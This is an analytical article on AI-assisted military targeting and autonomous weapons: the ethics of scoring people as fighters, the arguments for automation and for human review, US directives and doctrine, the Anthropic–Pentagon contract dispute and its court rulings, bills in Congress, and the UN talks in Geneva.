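More attacks could also end a war sooner. A year-long war with 200 civilian deaths a month would kill 2,400 civilians. At 500 a month, the war would have to end in less than five months to kill fewer. That is possible, but the additional targets are probably less important to the enemy, since the force previously thought they were not worth 100 hours of work. The people living next to them have just as much to lose as those living next to more important targets.

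Heyns also worries that governments may start wars they would otherwise avoid if they can attack without risking their own soldiers. In such cases, the alternative to using machines may be not to attack at all.

### Killing people for resembling fighters

A score raises a moral problem even if it is well calibrated.

1. Only facts about a particular person can justify killing that person.
2. A score shows only that people with similar data are usually fighters.
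3. That is a fact about other people.
4. A score alone therefore cannot justify killing anyone.

Courts face a similar problem. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. There is a 50.1% chance that a spectator picked at random did not pay, which seems to meet the usual civil standard that a claim be more likely than not. Yet it would be unjust to make that spectator pay, and the organisers could use the same evidence against all 1,000. In a 1945 case, a driver said that a bus had forced her off the road and sued the company that ran the only licensed bus route on the street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the odds alone did not prove the bus was the company's.

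One explanation is that this kind of evidence would be the same whether or not the accused was guilty. The rodeo's figures, for example, would hardly change if the defendant had bought a ticket. SKYNET's high score for the journalist Ahmad Zaidan had the same defect.

But courts also accept DNA evidence, which relies on statistics about how rare a profile is. If the defendant had not left the blood, the profile would almost certainly not match. This is a good reply to the second premise, because a score can include facts closely tied to what a person did. Twenty calls to a rocket crew, each just before it fired, would be hard to explain innocently. A uniform is also only evidence of membership, but civilians seldom wear one. Each feature should be judged by whether it would probably look different if the person were a civilian. Frequent changes of phone fail that test in a city under bombardment,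 because civilians there change phones often too.

Soldiers do not have to prove guilt as a court does, and they may have to act on weak evidence if someone is about to shoot. But a man asleep at home poses no such threat, and unlike a defendant, he has no chance to explain his phone records. Targeting mistakes are also likely to fall repeatedly on reporters, drivers and fighters' relatives, because their data looks suspicious for innocent reasons.

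Downey (2025) argues more broadly that AI's predictions create "phantasms of potential violence to justify the event of actual violence". This criticism fits attacks on people for what a model expects them to do. It is less fair when a tool is used to find existing members of an armed group, because investigators can check membership.

### The case for automation

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks machines could eventually spare civilians whom soldiers would kill. His main reason, given in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot at someone he cannot identify, while a robot can wait, move closer and risk destruction. It also feels no anger after losing comrades. Arkin adds that machines need not distort new information to fit what they expect, as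 the crew of the USS Vincennes did, and that robots working beside soldiers could report crimes the soldiers commit.

If a machine that selects targets without human review killed fewer civilians, using it could be a duty. Arkin compares this possible duty to Human Rights Watch's position that forces fighting in cities should use precision-guided weapons. Heyns opposes these machines on grounds of dignity, but he also mentions that using them might be obligatory and accepts that robots would not act out of panic or revenge.

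In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) argues that a state should use an autonomous weapon only where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do, and that the state must prove this. Heller expects machines to meet this standard at sea and in the air long before they meet it in crowded cities, if they ever do there. Many of the law's distinctions depend on things a sensor can detect, such as a uniform or raised hands. Such cues help much less when fighters dress like civilians, which is when armies have most reason to score people.

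The argument succeeds only if the tool causes fewer wrongful deaths than people doing the same job under the same conditions, and if the force does not offset the gain by carrying out more attacks. Both conditions are hard to establish. Bo notes that few statistics exist on human targeting errors, and that mistakes often come from people and software together. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, doubt that results from limited test data will carry over to a battlefield. Heller replies that armies cannot train soldiers for every situation either, and certainly cannot make them practise under a real fear of death.

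The people who set the rules must also stay calm, even though the software itself has no desire for revenge. An angry commander can lower the threshold for selecting targets or allow more civilian deaths per attack, and the software will apply the new setting to everyone on the list. This usually affects far more people than one soldier's anger would.

If those facts held, the argument would be very hard to reject, because refusing the tool would mean killing people whom the force could have spared. They may already hold for guns that shoot down rockets, but no public evidence comes close to showing that they hold for tools that score people. Arkin himself would limit these machines to narrow situations alongside soldiers, and he supports a moratorium until they meet international standards.

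### When review makes things worse

Suppose a system has been proved to err half as often as human reviewers. Over a year, reviewers working alone would mistakenly kill 100 civilians, and the system alone would kill 50. When reviewers can overrule the system, the total is 70, because they prevent 15 of those 50 deaths but cause 35 others by ordering attacks the system had rejected.

An easy remedy is to let reviewers reject attacks but not add any. The force then kills 35 civilians, fewer than the system would kill alone. Review becomes a dilemma only if rejecting attacks also leads to deaths. Suppose the reviewers also spare some real fighters, who go on to kill 35 other civilians, bringing the total back to 70.

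Heller wants to remove humans from targeting decisions if the machines can be trusted. A civilian who knew nothing about their own risk should agree, but people do know something about their risk. In a hypothetical territory with a million civilians, all the system's mistakes might fall on 10,000 whose data resembles a fighter's.

| Yearly risk of death | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
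| **10,000 people who resemble fighters** | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| **990,000 other civilians** | 0% | 0.0035% |

Human review raises the total number of deaths but makes the people in the greatest danger safer. They have a strong claim to review, partly because their risk is still 100 times that of their neighbours even with it, and partly because the force is more directly responsible for the people it kills than for those it fails to protect from someone else. The claim would be weaker if the fighters spared by review killed 3,500 civilians instead of 35, because review would then be hard to defend to those civilians' families. And if the system only shoots down rockets, there may be no particular group that its mistakes put at greater risk.

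The relatives of the dead are owed an explanation from a person who can give one. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on a target's name cannot explain the death, but the commander who decided to trust the system could. Reviewers can also rightly object to being kept in the process just so there is someone to blame.

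## Rules that require a human decision

A person normally approves each target that American forces attack, but no public American rule requires that approval in every case. The main existing and proposed rules set a weaker requirement.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09** | The Department of Defense | Be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
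| **Joint targeting doctrine (April 2026)** | American commanders | Avoid relying too much on AI output |
| **Responsible-AI tenets (2021)** | Nobody strictly, since they come from a memo | Oversee, test and monitor AI projects |
| **Senate committee's defence bill** | The Department, if the bill becomes law | Supervise the system and be able to stop it |
| **UN General Assembly resolutions** | Nobody | Discuss possible rules |

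### Directive 3000.09

The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz, who later co-wrote the study of West Point cadets, was then in charge of this policy at the Department. The directive also does not cover science and technology work, so a laboratory can apparently experiment with a weapon that picks its own targets before anyone has to review it.

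Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. One condition is that the weapon completes its attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else stops or asks for instructions. People must also be able to intervene if it starts to behave in unintended ways, according to the summary of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. These limits are useful, but a weapon can meet all of them and still attack an object that no person has seen.

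The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review, but not the legal part, if the military need is urgent. AGORA also includes the text of Section 1061, which amends the federal law on the armed forces to require notice of these waivers. Notice would make waivers harder to hide but would not prevent them.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reviews work. In 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). The public therefore does not know how many weapons have passed, failed or skipped the review.

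The directive mostly does not cover software that nominates targets, because such software is not a weapon. The definition of an autonomous weapon system has barely changed since the first version in 2012, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted at the time. No single part of a strike planned with Maven fits that definition.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the whole chain of software as a weapon system, including the programs that combine sensor data and select targets. The case for this is as strong as the case for giving such software a legal weapons review. But the approach needs a limit, because the Department has more than 300 AI projects, too many for three senior officials to examine properly. A narrower rule might work better, requiring a review only for software whose output can put a person, building or vehicle on a target list.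 That would cover Maven's rankings but not a program that schedules truck repairs.

### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), a wider memorandum on AI in national security. No update appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one.

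The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and commanders remain accountable for their use. But "controllability" means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A person could meet that standard by stopping a drone after its first mistaken attack. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it.

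This wording does not rule out a stricter directive. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum acknowledges the need to keep oversight of autonomous weapons. Adding detail on testing would also be reasonable, since NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The memorandum separately calls for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days. Good tests would help reduce recognition errors, but they would not require a person to review a target.

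### What the targeting doctrine foresees

Joint doctrine covers the choice of targets for any weapon, so it also covers the software that the directive leaves out. It is less strict than an order because commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. Neither the April 2026 revision nor the September 2024 version it replaced has been made public.

Its new chapter on the future of targeting describes AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring". According to NDTV, which carried Bloomberg's report, the chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also predicts that AI will catch false information by comparing data from several sources, the kind of check that might have helped in Minab.

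The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output "without human oversight". An appendix on the history of automation in targeting states that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide any.

The Joint Staff replied that the revision resulted from a multi-year process and that key updates included the AI chapter and a greater focus on reducing civilian harm. A Department official said that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", which describes current practice but does not commit the Department to maintaining it.

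The doctrine's firmest statement is that commanders are responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. This establishes who is accountable for an attack, but it does not require the commander or anyone else to examine the target first.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. According to AP, he added that people must be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". That confidence would have to come from testing the system, because no person would choose each target.

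### Six tenets and ten projects

In 2021 the Department sent its staff a memo with six tenets for "responsible AI", mostly about oversight, verification, monitoring and cooperation with allies. On 14 October 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, published a rare look at how well projects follow them. It surveyed officials about ten projects, including tools that automatically identify targets. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), from the Arizona public radio station KJZZ, reports the main answers.

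| Answer | Projects |
|---|---|
| **Team had identified risks in operational use** | 6 of 10 |
| **Requirements not aligned with the tenets** | 4 of 10 |
| **Official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment** | 3 of 10 |

The first row may be good news, because a team that has looked for risks and found some is safer than one that hasn't looked. The third row is more worrying, because only monitoring during use can reveal changes like the shift in how people in Gaza used their phones.

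GAO surveyed only ten projects and did not pick them at random. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share of misaligned projects among the 300 could be anywhere from about one in eight to three in four. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps towards the tenets. Officials were reporting on their own work, so the results probably overstate how well the projects follow the tenets.

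Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a "department instruction", so a project that ignores them has not broken a rule. Because the tenets are about managing a project, a team could follow all six and still build a tool whose users approve targets in seconds.

The office that is supposed to help had only three of its ten authorised staff in February 2026. If those three divided the more than 300 projects among themselves, each would have about two working days a year per project, and they also have to train others. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council where the services compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the Department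 told GAO that they had difficulties during that time that the council could have eased.

GAO asked the Department to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Department agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring, so the agreement may not change much soon.

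### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic

Contracts can also limit what the military does with AI. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. This language lets the Department use a model for anything the law allows and prevents the supplier from adding its own limits.

Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its main reason for the weapons ban was that AI is not yet reliable enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also insisted that people should make the final decision to use force.

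Hegseth held that Anthropic must permit every use the Department considered lawful. When talks failed, he announced in late February that he would label the company a supply chain risk, and he formally did so on 3 March. AP describes the label as a protection against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Trump also tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude.

The Department's best argument is that people could die if a missile-defence system relied on a language model and the model stopped because it classified the situation as a forbidden use. Emil Michael, the Department's research chief, also argued on democratic grounds that no private company should "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Unlike AI companies, elected governments do answer to voters for how they fight.

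However, a company that builds a model may know better than its customer where the model fails, and a supplier is normally free to refuse a job. The argument about democracy is also weaker when the elected government has not written the rule. Allowing "any lawful use" restricts use only where the law does, and American law does not clearly require a human decision before a weapon attacks.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts have reached opposite results.

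| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| **Result** | For Anthropic | For the Department, by 2 to 1 |
| **Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views?** | Yes | No, it followed from refusing a contract term |

Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the California judge, Rita Lin, also blocked the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic. Under the Washington ruling, the Department can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

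MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Department could reasonably fear that a critical system might "fail to engage".

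Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Her argument against the label is persuasive, because Anthropic had announced the limits and a saboteur would have hidden them. It does not address the Department's practical concern, but the Department could have resolved that by buying a different model.

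In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Department's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced the decision first and found the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that developers will avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the Department dislikes can get them blacklisted.

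On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), but three cases are little evidence for a forecast. By early December, the court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case.

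None of these rulings is about whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or safe. Anthropic's limit would not have covered most of the practices that critics of targeting software object to, because an officer who hurriedly signs a list that Claude ranked has still formally made the decision.

Other companies accepted the Department's terms. xAI agreed to any lawful use of Grok. OpenAI agreed to all lawful purposes in February, on the condition that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. How much this condition restricts depends on those rules, and Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" judgement but does not require anyone to approve each target.

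The June memorandum extended the Department's position to all of national security. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. A supplier that wants a human decision before an attack will now find it very hard to insist on one, so the requirement would have to come from the government.

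### Bills in Congress

Congress could write a rule that neither the Secretary of Defense nor the President could cancel alone. The most advanced attempt is in the defence authorisation bill for 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its contents. The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds that systems must

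- let human operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack,
- have a fail-safe that returns them to manual control,
- give operators adequate data to monitor them, and
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

It would also turn the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing and create a collection of reports on failures and near misses.

Records could make the most difference. After Minab, investigators had to work out whether a person or an algorithm had put the school on the list, which a good record would settle in minutes. A trained model's "logic" is hard to record, but a system can save the model version, the data it received, the score, the threshold, and how long the reviewer had the file open. That time would show whether the review was nominal.

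The bill has large gaps. It sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require evidence from outside the system. It also doesn't require an operator who can end an attack to approve it beforehand, so a weapon with a human on the loop would comply. The committee wants the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, which gives commanders little encouragement to read the human requirements strictly. The bill also gives new work to the Department's testing office, which has lost about half its staff and whose budget the Department has asked to cut by two-thirds.

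The bill is much firmer on nuclear weapons. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid AI from choosing the targets of nuclear weapons, but this one would not. That gap matters, as it does with conventional weapons, because a president who decides to launch may be choosing from a list that software drew up.

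Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act comes closer to plainly requiring a human decision. It would bar the Department from letting an autonomous weapon kill without a person's authorisation. But because this rule applies to autonomous weapons, it would not give the person who approves a target list more time or information. The House committee's version of the defence bill would cover such lists by extending the directive, with its vague standard, to mission planning.

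None of this is law yet. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final defence bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. The main obstacles are total spending and Iran, not AI. The AI text has a fair chance of surviving into 2027 even if the bill does not. It largely follows a proposal by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, and Reed is in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

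### The talks in Geneva

An American law would bind only American forces. States have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts particular conventional weapons. The talks require consensus, so a single country can block a text.

Partly for that reason, supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. A second, adopted a year later by 166 to 3, set up consultations in New York. The resolutions are not binding, but they show that most governments want to go further than the largest military powers do. Russia voted against both. The United States supported both but voted against a third in 2025.

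More than 120 states, including Austria, Mexico and the Philippines, want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Most favour banning weapons that nobody can adequately control or use lawfully and restricting the rest, for example by limiting the types of target and how long and how widely a weapon may search. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", wanted a treaty by 2026.

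The United States and Russia both argue that the existing law of war is enough. That law applies to every attack, but it doesn't specify how much of the work a person must do, which the talks are supposed to settle. China has supported a ban in principle, but a very narrow one. Its 2022 working paper described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost no weapons that an army would want to buy, and none of the drones in Libya, Zaporizhzhia or Bakhmut would clearly qualify.

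On 21 November 2026 the governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules and gave their experts two years to draft a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), from The Science Diplomat, reports that the governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Since either country can still block an agreement, a weak or nonbinding text is more likely than a strict treaty. Supporters of a strict treaty could instead negotiate one outside the convention, as states did with landmines in 1997, but the countries that build the most autonomous weapons would probably not join.

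Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the systems that have nominated the most targets so far. An army that used Lavender as Abraham's sources describe and then sent a piloted aircraft to carry out the strike would not be using an autonomous weapon.
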